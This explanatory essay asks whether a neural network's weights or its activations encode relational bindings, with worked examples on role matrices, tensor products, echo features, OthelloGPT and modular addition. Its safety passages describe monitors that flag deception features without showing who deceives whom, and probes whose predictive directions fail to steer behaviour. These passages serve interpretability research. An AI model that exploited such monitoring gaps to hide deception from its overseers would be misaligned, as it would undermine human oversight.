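# Whether circuits rather than activations carry relational structure in neural networks

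## The argument and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Much recent work in the field describes a network's internal state as a list of active features, which are internal signals that each stand for a recognisable property, such as "duck" or "mistake in this code". A list of properties leaves out how they relate to each other, and researchers disagree about how networks represent those relations. One possible answer is that the network's connections, its circuits, carry them. Whether this works depends on the kind of relation and on what "circuit" means.

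A network that receives a picture of a duck perched on a capybara might have the features "duck", "capybara" and "perched on" active. The same three features would be active if the capybara were perched on the duck. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use this pair of scenes to show a limit of any representation that only adds up one vector per feature. Addition has no order, so the sum represents an unordered set of features.

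We will call the resulting objection the binding critique. Binding means recording which items go together, or which item fills which role, on a given occasion. In the first picture the duck fills the top role, and in the second the capybara does. A feature list contains the items and perhaps the name of the relation, but it doesn't record which item fills which role.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, raise the same problem with "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", which produce the same sum. They point out that much of what language models do well depends on arrangement. For example, 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and "if P then Q" differs from "if Q then P". Zhang and McCoy (2026) give an especially clear example in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They trained small networks to reverse sequences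 of numbers, so that 2, 1, 7 becomes 7, 1, 2. A "bag-of-numbers" containing 2, 1 and 7 fits 2, 7, 1 just as well. Yet the networks reached perfect accuracy even though they had to pack each sequence into a single vector before reversing it, so that vector must have encoded the order. The binding critique, at least in this form, therefore applies to researchers' descriptions of networks. A network can handle order perfectly well even when the feature list that researchers extract from it has lost the order.

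One could fix the list by adding a separate feature for every pairing of a word and a position, such as "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object". McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work this way, because the vocabulary would need an entry for every combination.

The gap matters for safety because researchers hope to use features to warn of dangerous behavior. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found features for deception, power-seeking and sycophancy among millions of others in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Suppose a monitor reports that the features "deceive", "user" and "assistant" are all active. The assistant may be lying to the user, or the user may be lying to the assistant, for instance by posing as a doctor to get instructions for making a drug. The user may also be asking the assistant about a novel in which a third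 person lies. The monitor would report the same list of features in all three cases, even though they call for quite different responses.

Templeton and colleagues also warn that knowing about lies differs from being capable of lying, and that both differ from actually lying. They add that a satisfactory analysis of safety-relevant features would probably require understanding the circuits those features take part in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of probes in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Probes are small classifiers that read a property off a network's internal state. A probe can flag deceptive reasoning, but ruling out a false alarm takes further experiments, and finding out why the model deceives takes more analysis after that.

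### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic involving two kinds of numbers. Training sets the weights, or parameters, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each input. The two animal pictures pass through the same weights but produce different activations.

The activations at one place in the network form a vector, or a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space, though Barez and colleagues also allow more complicated shapes. They require a candidate feature to meet two conditions. Its activation must predict the presence of the concept it represents, and changing it must change the model's behaviour in the matching way. Testing the second condition requires an intervention, in which researchers replace part of the network's activations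 or weights and observe how the output changes.

On the linear representation hypothesis, which lies behind most feature lists, the activation vector x is a weighted sum:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is the direction of one feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. On any one input, most of the a's are zero.

The number of features, m, can exceed the number of dimensions because a high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. As long as few features are active at once, the small overlaps interfere little, and projecting x onto a feature's direction recovers roughly its strength. This arrangement is called superposition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an example in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer spreads the car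 signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. This saves neurons as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture. It also makes the network harder for researchers to interpret, because single neurons no longer have single meanings. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Templeton and colleagues recovered the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a very large set. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and feature activity, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero. The largest set had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word), and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. A feature list is therefore a few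 hundred labelled numbers per token, plus an unlabelled remainder. Whether such a list could be complete is a separate dispute.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains composition with coloured shapes. A network could devote one neuron to each pairing of colour and shape. A compositional network instead has a neuron for "green" and a neuron for "square", and a green square activates both. This needs fewer neurons and works for one object at a time. But a picture of a red circle and a blue square activates "red", "circle", "blue" and "square", exactly as a picture of a blue circle and a red square would. Olah lists the ability to represent such a set of objects as an advantage of using one neuron per pairing. Composition in this sense means that features add together. It is weaker than binding, which records which features belong to the same object, so showing that a network composes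 features does not show where it keeps the pairings.

### How a transformer moves information

The language models in this dispute are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens and maintains one vector for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its results back. If h is the stream that enters a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

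Attn is the attention part of the layer. MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez and colleagues summarise the usual view that attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote.

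An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. The analysis that later work on heads builds on comes from Elhage and colleagues, who showed that a head's calculation falls into two separable parts. The first part fixes how much each position takes from each earlier position and from itself:

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

Here x contains the vectors of all the positions. Multiplying the vector at one position by W_Q gives a query, and multiplying the vector at another by W_K gives a key. The better the query and key match, the higher the score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. (Working models also divide the scores by a constant first.) The table of shares, A, is the attention pattern. The second part fixes what the head copies:

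output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

W_V extracts a value from each source position j, and W_O writes the result into the stream at the destination i. Elhage and colleagues combine these matrices with the attention pattern A as h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x. In this tensor product, A mixes information across positions, while W_O W_V acts on each vector separately.

The four W's in these formulas are weights, while x and A are activations, which the network recomputes for every text. Suppose a text contains "Anna lives in Perm", and a head at "Perm" attends mostly to "Anna". The head adds to the vector at "Perm" whatever W_O W_V extracts from the vector at "Anna". If the text has Boris in place of Anna, the same four matrices can add information about Boris instead.

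Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They use a thought experiment to show how cleanly the parts separate. If we run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with the patterns frozen at those values, the next-token scores become a linear function of the input tokens.

The separation also has a drawback, which looks like a small binding failure. If a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and what it copies from "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in each case, so it cannot pair "in" with "mind" and "at" with "bay". Elhage and colleagues report frequently seeing such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

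Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. Their car detector, for example, takes input from window and wheel features in the previous layer. Its weights favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, so the weights contain a relation, "above".

Researchers on language models have since widened the term "circuit". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that a circuit can also connect whole components such as attention heads. Its example is the induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues found, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains the name Dursley as the three tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" later appears again. One head has already recorded in the residual stream at "urs" that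 "D" came just before. A second head, at the new "D", finds that information and raises the probability of "urs".

### A program and its memory

In the informal 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program. The network's parameters correspond to the program's binary code, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory while it runs. A feature direction corresponds to a variable, a location in memory with its own meaning.

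Olah uses the comparison to argue that finding the variables is probably the central task. A statement such as y = x + 5 is no use to an engineer who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a network's parameter describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so one can understand it only by understanding the activations on both sides. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a 2020 computer vision conference, had already set out the corresponding order of work, which is to understand all the neurons first and then the weights that connect them. The meanings of x and y also depend, ultimately, on what operations elsewhere in the program do with them. Olah allows an exception for some special networks, including transformers with attention layers only, where linearity lets one describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs and skip the variables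 in between.

The comparison with a computer program helps the defender of features considerably. Nobody criticises a list of a program's variables for leaving out the logic, because the logic is in the code. But the comparison also gives a reason for caution, which Olah's note does not develop because it has a different purpose. An engineer who has the complete code but cannot read the memory knows what the program does with x and y, but not their values on this run.

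### The circuits reply

The reply to the binding critique takes the first half of that comparison and makes an argument of it:

1. The features active on an input are the network's vocabulary for that input. They show which properties the network represents, and one should not ask more of them.
2. Weights connect features to one another, and features together with their weighted connections form circuits.
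3. Circuits contain the rules by which features combine, and these include relations between the things that the features stand for.
4. Researchers can find and read circuits once they understand the features at either end.
5. Therefore the relations that are missing from a feature list are not missing from an account of the network in terms of features and circuits.

This argument is a reconstruction. Others have put forward its premises, but no one seems to have made the whole argument against the binding critique. Olah and colleagues claim that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, which is the first half of premise 1, and they state premise 2 in nearly the same words. They also hold premise 4, with the qualification that neurons with several unrelated meanings are an obstacle. They call all of these claims speculative. For premise 3, they give examples such as the car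 detector, but they don't assert the general version, which covers every relation a critic might raise.

Rai and colleagues come closest to stating the reply directly. They write that studying features helps researchers understand what information a model's activations encode, but not how the model extracts features from the input, how features interact, or how the model uses them. Circuits, they say, bridge this gap. This covers all of premise 1 and something close to the conclusion. But the gap they describe concerns how features interact inside the computation. They do not mention roles and fillers, or scenes with the same features in a different arrangement.

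Interactions between features are a strong reason to look beyond a list of active features. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) asks whether the joint effect of several features can be predicted by summing their separate effects. A list doesn't guarantee this, because later computation can make features reinforce, suppress or depend on one another. The test is to keep or remove subsets of features on a given prompt, hold everything else in the activations constant, and measure the response later in the network. If the joint effect of "deceive" and "user" can't be predicted from the effect of each alone, explaining it requires studying the connections between them.

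The problem is in premise 3, where "relation" can mean two things. It can mean a relation between features in the computation, such as one feature exciting another, or a relation between the things represented, such as a duck being on top of a capybara. In the car detector the two match, since the excitatory connections have the same spatial layout as the windows and wheels of a car. This is possible because nearly every car has its windows above its wheels. With a duck and a capybara, either animal may be on top, and the weights are the same in both cases.

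### Stored relations and prompt-specific bindings

A stored relation is a relation or rule that holds across inputs, such as which capital belongs to which country. A prompt-specific binding is a pairing that holds only in the current input, such as which person in a story lives in Perm.

Templeton and colleagues give an example that depends on stored relations. They had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball; the answer is Sacramento. They switched off the active features one at a time, and the five that most affected the answer represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. A list of these five features does not include the facts that Bryant played for the Lakers, that the Lakers play in Los Angeles, or that Sacramento is California's capital. All three facts were fixed before anyone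 typed the sentence and would apply equally to a differently worded question, so it is reasonable to look for them in the weights. Wattenberg and Viégas mention one form they might take, a fixed linear map for each relation that takes one entity's vector approximately to the other's.

By contrast, training does not settle who is in Perm if one prompt has Anna there and Boris in Omsk, and the next has them the other way round. Experiments on binding deliberately use made-up facts like these. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work of this type, in which researchers look for whatever links the entity "Alice" to the attribute "Laos", a link that general knowledge about people named Alice would not reveal.

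Networks usually use stored relations and prompt-specific ones together. The induction circuit contains a stored rule, roughly "find what followed this token last time and predict it again", and applies it to facts about one text, such as "urs" having followed "D". Similarly, a model may well have stored a great deal about what deceiving someone involves, but the person reading the monitor wants to know who is deceiving whom in this conversation, which is a prompt-specific binding.

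The distinction also shows up in circuit diagrams. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares two diagrams for a feature that is active on variants of the word "all". The first uses only the weights, and the second traces the computation on the prompt "The team completed all". Two strong incoming connections appear in both. The second also has connections that depend on the earlier words of the prompt, which a diagram made from weights alone cannot include. People call both of these circuits, so the circuits reply is a different claim depending on which one premise 2 is about.

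The subject matter of a relation also doesn't determine whether it is a stored relation or a binding. "The capital of California is Sacramento" is a stored relation for any model that has learned it. A prompt that begins "Suppose California has moved its capital to Fresno" creates a binding with the same subject and relation. To answer under that supposition, the model has to use the binding and ignore the capital stored in its weights.

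## How adding features loses order, and what restores it

A network that handles prompt-specific bindings must combine feature vectors in a way that preserves which item fills which role. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this over the decades. Wattenberg and Viégas sort most of them into three classes: those that rely on matrices, on products of vectors, or on references between tokens. The duck and capybara example can show how each class works numerically, what a feature list would contain, and how much knowing the weights would help.

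### Why a sum is only a set

Suppose a network's activations have four dimensions, with duck = (1, 0, 0, 0) and capybara = (0, 1, 0, 0). Under the additive model, x = a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, the vector for the duck perched on the capybara is

duck + capybara = (1, 1, 0, 0)

The vector for the capybara perched on the duck is capybara + duck, which is also (1, 1, 0, 0). The two scenes would still share a vector if we chose different vectors for the animals, and a vector for "perched on" would add the same amount to both. The sum represents only which features are present and how strong each one is.

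A network could use the strengths to encode position, giving the animal on top a strength of 2 and the animal underneath a strength of 1, so that the scenes become (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0). But the network may need the strengths for something else. McCoy and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a strength might correspond to the model's confidence that a concept is present. If strength also encoded position, a duck on top detected with low confidence could have the same strength as a duck underneath detected with high confidence.

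### Marking roles with matrices

A more robust method uses two fixed matrices, A and B, one for each role. The vector for the ordered pair (x, y) is then

r = Ax + By

Let A mark the animal on top and B the animal underneath. For A, take the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. For B, take the matrix that moves the first two coordinates into the last two places, so that (p, q, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, p, q). The two scenes are now

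duck on capybara: (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

capybara on duck: (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The vectors differ, and later layers can recover the roles from them. The dot product of r with A·duck, which is (1, 0, 0, 0), tests whether the duck is on top. It equals 1 for the first scene and 0 for the other. The dot product of r with B·duck, which is (0, 0, 1, 0), tests whether the duck is underneath.

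Real networks need not use separate dimensions for the two roles. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that A and B could be random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. If the m feature vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, the 2m vectors Av₁, …, Avₘ, Bv₁, …, Bvₘ will probably be nearly perpendicular too, and the same tests will work approximately. The two roles can therefore share all the dimensions, in superposition. However, twice as many directions now overlap in the same space, so reading errors grow. Using a separate matrix for every place in a long list would limit how many features the network could use.

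Matrices can also represent nesting. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a tree in which each parent has the vector M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of its two children. A duck on a capybara that is itself on a goat would be

M₁·duck + M₂(M₁·capybara + M₂·goat)

This sum contains the capybara vector multiplied by M₂M₁. The order of matrix multiplication usually matters, so each place in the tree has its own product and therefore its own version of the capybara vector.

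In a transformer, the matrix W_O W_V, which determines what an attention head copies, could similarly act as a role matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas call the analogy suggestive but not exact. Other parts of the network are nonlinear, a single head's matrix preserves only a few of its input's dimensions, and different heads don't necessarily use nearly perpendicular directions.

### Echo features

Sparse autoencoders are a form of dictionary learning, and the dictionary's entries are the directions they find. Suppose researchers train one on the four-dimensional network, using scenes in which the top and bottom places vary independently and may be empty. The natural dictionary has four entries: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Two of these stand for the duck and two for the capybara.

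Independence matters here because, if the training data contained only the two original scenes, a dictionary with one entry per scene would rebuild the data perfectly and be even sparser. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the usual training objective doesn't directly reward recovering a particular structure.

Wattenberg and Viégas make the general argument with z = x + Ay. They assume that x and y are independent and that each of the m features appears in each of them with probability 1/m. Then z is a sparse sum of 2m nearly perpendicular vectors, and a good dictionary-learning method will probably find all of them:

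v₁, …, vₘ, Av₁, …, Avₘ

They call v and Av echo features, because both represent the same concept in different positions.

Nothing in the dictionary connects the echoes. In the worked example, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, so by that measure the duck on top is as different from the duck underneath as it is from the capybara. Their positions in the dictionary don't connect them either, because the order of the entries is arbitrary, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Researchers who look at the pictures that activate each entry might label these two "duck on top" and "duck underneath" and notice the connection. But they would have to examine the entries one by one, and a dictionary can have millions.

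Still, a list of echo features is better than the binding critique suggests. For the vector (1, 0, 0, 1), the active entries are "duck on top" and "capybara underneath", which is enough to reconstruct the scene. The simple form of the critique therefore holds for lists whose entries represent animals, but not for lists whose entries represent animals in roles. However, the second kind of list doesn't encode that the two duck entries concern the same animal.

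Suppressing (1, 0, 0, 0) to remove ducks from the network's representation would not remove the ducks that are underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas give a hypothetical example with toxic text, in which a layer adds to each token's vector a rotated copy of the previous token's vector, so that tᵢ becomes tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁. Toxicity can then appear as the original vector v, the rotated vector Av, or both. If researchers train a probe only on the last token of each prompt, and that token is a harmless function word, the probe may learn Av alone. It could predict toxic output well, but subtracting Av from the activations would leave v untouched. This could help explain why several research groups have found that the best direction for predicting a behaviour differs from the best direction for changing it.

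Knowing the role matrices A and B restores the missing connection. Multiplying (1, 0, 0, 0) by B gives (0, 0, 1, 0), and multiplying (0, 1, 0, 0) by B gives (0, 0, 0, 1). Researchers could then sort a dictionary of 2m entries into m concepts in two roles, and Wattenberg and Viégas expect that knowing such matrices would greatly help to organise real dictionaries. They also suggest working backwards, by looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many redundant features. In n dimensions, some matrix will send any n linearly independent vectors to any n targets, so the transformation would have to fit more than n pairs to count as evidence.

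This is the best formal case for the circuits reply. The role matrices are part of the weights, stay the same on every input, and relate features in a way that the list omits. But they don't distinguish the two scenes, which already differ in their activations, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Someone who knew only A and B could work out how the network would represent either scene, but not which one it had received.

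### Two pairs at once

Now add a hen perched on a goat. Four animals in two roles need eight coordinates: four for the animals on top and four for the animals underneath, in the order duck, capybara, hen, goat. Adding the role-marked vectors for both pairs gives

duck on capybara, hen on goat: (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1)

Suppose the birds change places:

duck on goat, hen on capybara: (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1)

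The vectors are identical. They record that the duck and the hen are on top and that the capybara and the goat are underneath, but not which bird is on which mammal. Choosing other matrices cannot help, because

(Ax₁ + By₁) + (Ax₂ + By₂) = A(x₁ + x₂) + B(y₁ + y₂)

and the right-hand side depends only on the set of animals on top and the set of animals underneath.

This failure is more serious than an incomplete feature list. If r is everything the network retains about the scene, then the network itself has lost the pairing, and neither a later layer nor a researcher using A and B can recover it.

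A network could avoid the problem by using more roles, with matrices A₁ and B₁ for one pair and A₂ and B₂ for another. Each additional pair would need two more matrices, and the duck would have four echoes instead of two. The same farmyard would also have two different vectors, depending on which pair the network put in which slots. This may be acceptable for text, where one clause comes before the other. McCoy and colleagues studied sentences that join two clauses with "and", each with its own subject, verb and object. A role-marked sum can represent these only if it gives the two subjects different roles.

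### Multiplying vectors

The alternative is to multiply the two animals' vectors. The outer product xyᵀ is a table that contains every coordinate of x multiplied by every coordinate of y. With one coordinate per animal, the outer product of duck and capybara has a single 1, in the duck's row and the capybara's column. Adding the outer product of hen and goat gives:

| On top | Duck underneath | Capybara underneath | Hen underneath | Goat underneath |
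|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Capybara | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Goat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the birds change places, the 1s move to duck–goat and hen–capybara, so the two farmyards have different tables. Order within a pair survives too, because putting the capybara on the duck would place the 1 in the capybara's row and the duck's column. To find out what is on the capybara, multiply the table by the capybara's vector:

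(duck·capybaraᵀ + hen·goatᵀ)·capybara = 1·duck + 0·hen = duck

If the animals' vectors overlap slightly, the answer is approximate.

This is a version of a general construction, the tensor product representation. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, treats a structure as a set of fillers in roles and represents it by the sum

Σ f ⊗ r

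Here f is the vector of a filler, r is the vector of its role, and ⊗ forms the table of all products of their coordinates. Smolensky wanted to improve on networks with one unit for every possible element in every possible position. Such a network leaves most of its units idle at any moment, has a rigid limit on sequence length, and gives similar sequences unrelated representations. In a tensor product, both fillers and roles can be patterns over many units. If the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a linear operation recovers each filler exactly. Accuracy declines gradually as the network fills more roles.

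Tensor products do not solve the farmyard problem automatically. For any fixed role vector r, the product f ⊗ r depends linearly on f, so some matrix turns f into f ⊗ r. Role matrices and tensor products with a fixed set of roles therefore describe the same scheme. With duck = (1, 0), capybara = (0, 1), "on top" = (1, 0) and "underneath" = (0, 1), the tensor product for the duck on the capybara, written out as a row of numbers, is (1, 0, 0, 1) again. Smolensky's condition for exact recovery is that each role has only one filler. Adding the hen breaks this condition because "on top" then has two fillers.

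The sum of xyᵀ over pairs avoids this problem by using different roles. The duck's role is "on the capybara", and the hen's is "on the goat". Smolensky's construction allows roles like these, which depend on other items in the structure. In one of Smolensky's examples, the vowel in "week" has the role of coming between "w" and "k". The longer account, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990), also defines products of three vectors, which a network could use to represent both perching and chasing. Smolensky began the work as a response to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, and whether the components of a tensor product are real constituents of the whole became a separate dispute.

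The drawback is that the table grows quickly. The outer product of two vectors with n coordinates has n² entries, and the product of three has n³. The largest vectors that McCoy and colleagues studied in language models had 5,376 coordinates, so one outer product would need about 29 million entries. In *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Gayler calls tensor products thoroughly impractical for this reason and describes a family of schemes that compress the table back to n coordinates.

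Compression saves space in the network but leaves a very large number of possible features. Wattenberg and Viégas write the compressed product as π(xyᵀ), where π is a fixed linear projection. If x is the sum of aᵢvᵢ and y is the sum of bⱼvⱼ, then

π(xyᵀ) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ)

Every pair of features now has its own direction, so m features can become as many as m². Four animals give 16 possible entries, and the 34 million features in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained would give more than 10¹⁵. Most of those combinations would never occur, and superposition could make room for many of the others. But many that do occur would be too rare for dictionary learning to find. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture". Texts about architecture and texts that call something inspiring may both be common enough to produce features, while texts that combine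 the two are not. Wattenberg and Viégas use "dark matter" for features that exist in a network but that standard methods fail to find.

The combinations that a method does find would be scattered, just as echo features are. "Duck on capybara" and "duck on goat" would be separate entries with no recorded connection to each other or to "duck". Wattenberg and Viégas see possible signs of this in a dictionary that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023. It had no general feature for English prepositions, but it had one for prepositions in scientific and statistical contexts and another for those in discussions of poetry. They present this explanation as speculation, and others are possible. They also suggest that a method that could factor such entries automatically would reduce a huge catalogue to a much smaller set of parts.

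### Evidence of shared parts in trained networks

Two years later, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) applied this kind of factoring to OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Earlier researchers had found that its activations encode the board. They could read the state of each of the 64 squares with three linear directions, one for a piece of the player about to move, one for an opponent's piece and one for an empty square. That makes 192 directions, and nothing in the list connects the three that belong to the same square.

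Lee and colleagues trained a probe with one vector for each square, one for each of the three states, and a linear map from the network's activations to a table that binds squares to states. The probe read the board with 99% accuracy, the same as the 192 separate directions, with 57.5% as many parameters. A standard method of compressing the 192 directions to that size reached only 85%. They could also calculate close approximations of the original directions from the shared vectors. When they replaced one square's product with another in the activations, the network's predicted legal moves changed almost exactly as the rules of Othello require.

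They show that the 192 directions share a structure that isn't visible when the directions are simply listed. They had to know in advance to look for squares and states, and they do not claim that OthelloGPT itself represents the board as a tensor product.

Zhang and McCoy found something very close to echo features in language. They fitted a tensor product, with one vector per word and one per grammatical role, to six models' vectors for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". From those shared vectors they calculated a complete sparse autoencoder, with separate entries for "actor as subject" and "actor as object". They scored each entry by how reliably it was more active when its word filled its role than when it did not. The calculated autoencoders scored between 95% and almost 100%, while those trained in the ordinary way scored between 73% and 98%. The calculated ones had an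 advantage, because Zhang and McCoy had specified the right pairings in advance. Still, a small set of shared vectors could generate all the echoes.

McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings to test whether the fitted tensor product had simply memorised a separate, unrelated vector for each one. For example, they might fit a tensor product to sentences in which "scientist" is never the subject, then use it on sentences in which it is. If the network gave every pairing an unrelated vector, the missing ones could not be worked out from the data. The best strategy would be to place the familiar words correctly and assign the remaining n words at random to the remaining n places, which succeeds with probability 1/n!, or one in six for three missing pairings.

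The fitted tensor products did substantially better than this for nearly every network. The exceptions were GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, and a small transformer trained to interleave letters. The successes included seven language models reading sentences with two clauses and four nouns. These models' vectors for "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" must therefore have something systematic in common.

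McCoy and colleagues also tested which roles language models use when they represent lists of words. They compared roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends of the list, with roles based on the preceding word. The preceding-word scheme resembles the outer product of duck and capybara, since one item serves as the role of another. It fitted the models' vectors substantially worse than the positional scheme, even though it had 301 roles and the positional scheme had only 12. At least for lists, the models seem to mark each word's position rather than multiply neighbouring words together.

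These results weaken the circuits reply in one respect. In all three studies, researchers recovered the connection between echoes by fitting a structured model to activations from many inputs, not by reading it from the network's weights. Role matrices would be enough to provide this information, but they are not the only source.

### Shared identifiers

Outer products have trouble when the same kind of item appears twice. Suppose the duck is on one capybara and the hen is on another. The sum is

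duck·capybaraᵀ + hen·capybaraᵀ = (duck + hen)·capybaraᵀ

which is also the table for both birds sitting on a single capybara. The linguist Ray Jackendoff called this difficulty "the problem of 2". Gayler illustrates it with a little star and a red star, whose combined vector is the same as that of one star that is both little and red. Gayler's solution is to give each object an identity vector and multiply all of the object's properties by it.

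Transformers could use a simpler version, because they maintain a separate vector for each token. Wattenberg and Viégas compare it to a database in which two records belong together if they contain the same ID. As they describe the work of Feng and Steinhardt, whose experiments on language models first suggested the idea, there is a matrix A_id that extracts a small part of each token's vector. Two tokens t₁ and t₂ are bound to each other if

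A_id t₁ ≈ A_id t₂

In the farmyard, the vectors at "duck" and "capybara" might both contain the identifier (0.6, 0.8), while those at "hen" and "goat" contain (−0.8, 0.6). If the birds change places, the capybara and the goat exchange identifiers. Two capybaras can have different identifiers because they are different tokens. The scheme depends on keeping the tokens separate, because adding all four vectors would also add their identifiers and lose the pairing.

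Identifiers are another candidate for dark matter. The pair (0.6, 0.8) has no meaning of its own, and in the next text the network could give the duck and the capybara (−1, 0) instead. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that different identifiers only need to be far apart, so within any one text they could be effectively random. Dictionary learning depends on directions that recur across many inputs, and identifiers may not recur in any useful way. Even if a sparse autoencoder assigned an entry to (0.6, 0.8), the texts that activate it would be about ducks, goats, people and cities with nothing in common. An ordinary probe has a similar problem, because no property of a single token corresponds to the identifier.

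The binding is in the comparison between two tokens. For example, in BERT, an older language model, researchers found a matrix M such that the squared distance between Mt₁ and Mt₂ approximates the number of steps between two words in the sentence's grammatical tree, a number that no single word's vector contains. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore suggest applying dictionary learning to the differences between token vectors, which might produce features for relations. This could work well for grammar, but identifiers would remain awkward. If two tokens share an identifier, A_id(t₁ − t₂) is close to zero, so the sign that they belong together would be that no feature is active in that part of the difference.

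## What fixed weights can hold: stored relations and operations

The role matrices in the duck and capybara example were hypothetical. Trained networks give more direct evidence that weights contain information a feature list lacks. The simplest case is two networks that start with nearly the same features but use them differently.

### One vocabulary, two algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on modular addition, which is how hours add up on a clock: 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. Their clock had 59 numbers. Each network learned a vector for every number, and in the two networks they studied most closely, these vectors lay on circles. On one circle, the vector for the number a was approximately

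E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

where k is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle. Each network had several circles with different values of k. A list of input features would look much the same for both networks, since it would give each number's position on each circle.

One network uses the Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had already found in similar networks. It adds angles. On an ordinary clock, measured clockwise from 12, the 10 is at 300° and the 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, where the 1 is. The network has coordinates instead of angles, so it relies on the identity

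cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and its counterpart for the sine. Both identities multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, which attention makes possible. The network then gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The other network uses what Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm. It averages the two vectors, which gives the point halfway between the two numbers, somewhere inside the circle. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 12 and 1 lies in the direction 15°. The midpoints of 11 and 2 and of 10 and 3 lie in the same direction, closer to the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies in exactly the opposite direction. All four pairs add up to 1, and all four midpoints are on one line through the centre. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line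 the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values, which are easy to build from the network's ReLU units (they turn negative numbers into zero), and doesn't require multiplying the inputs. The score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, makes the algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close and produce a weak signal. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

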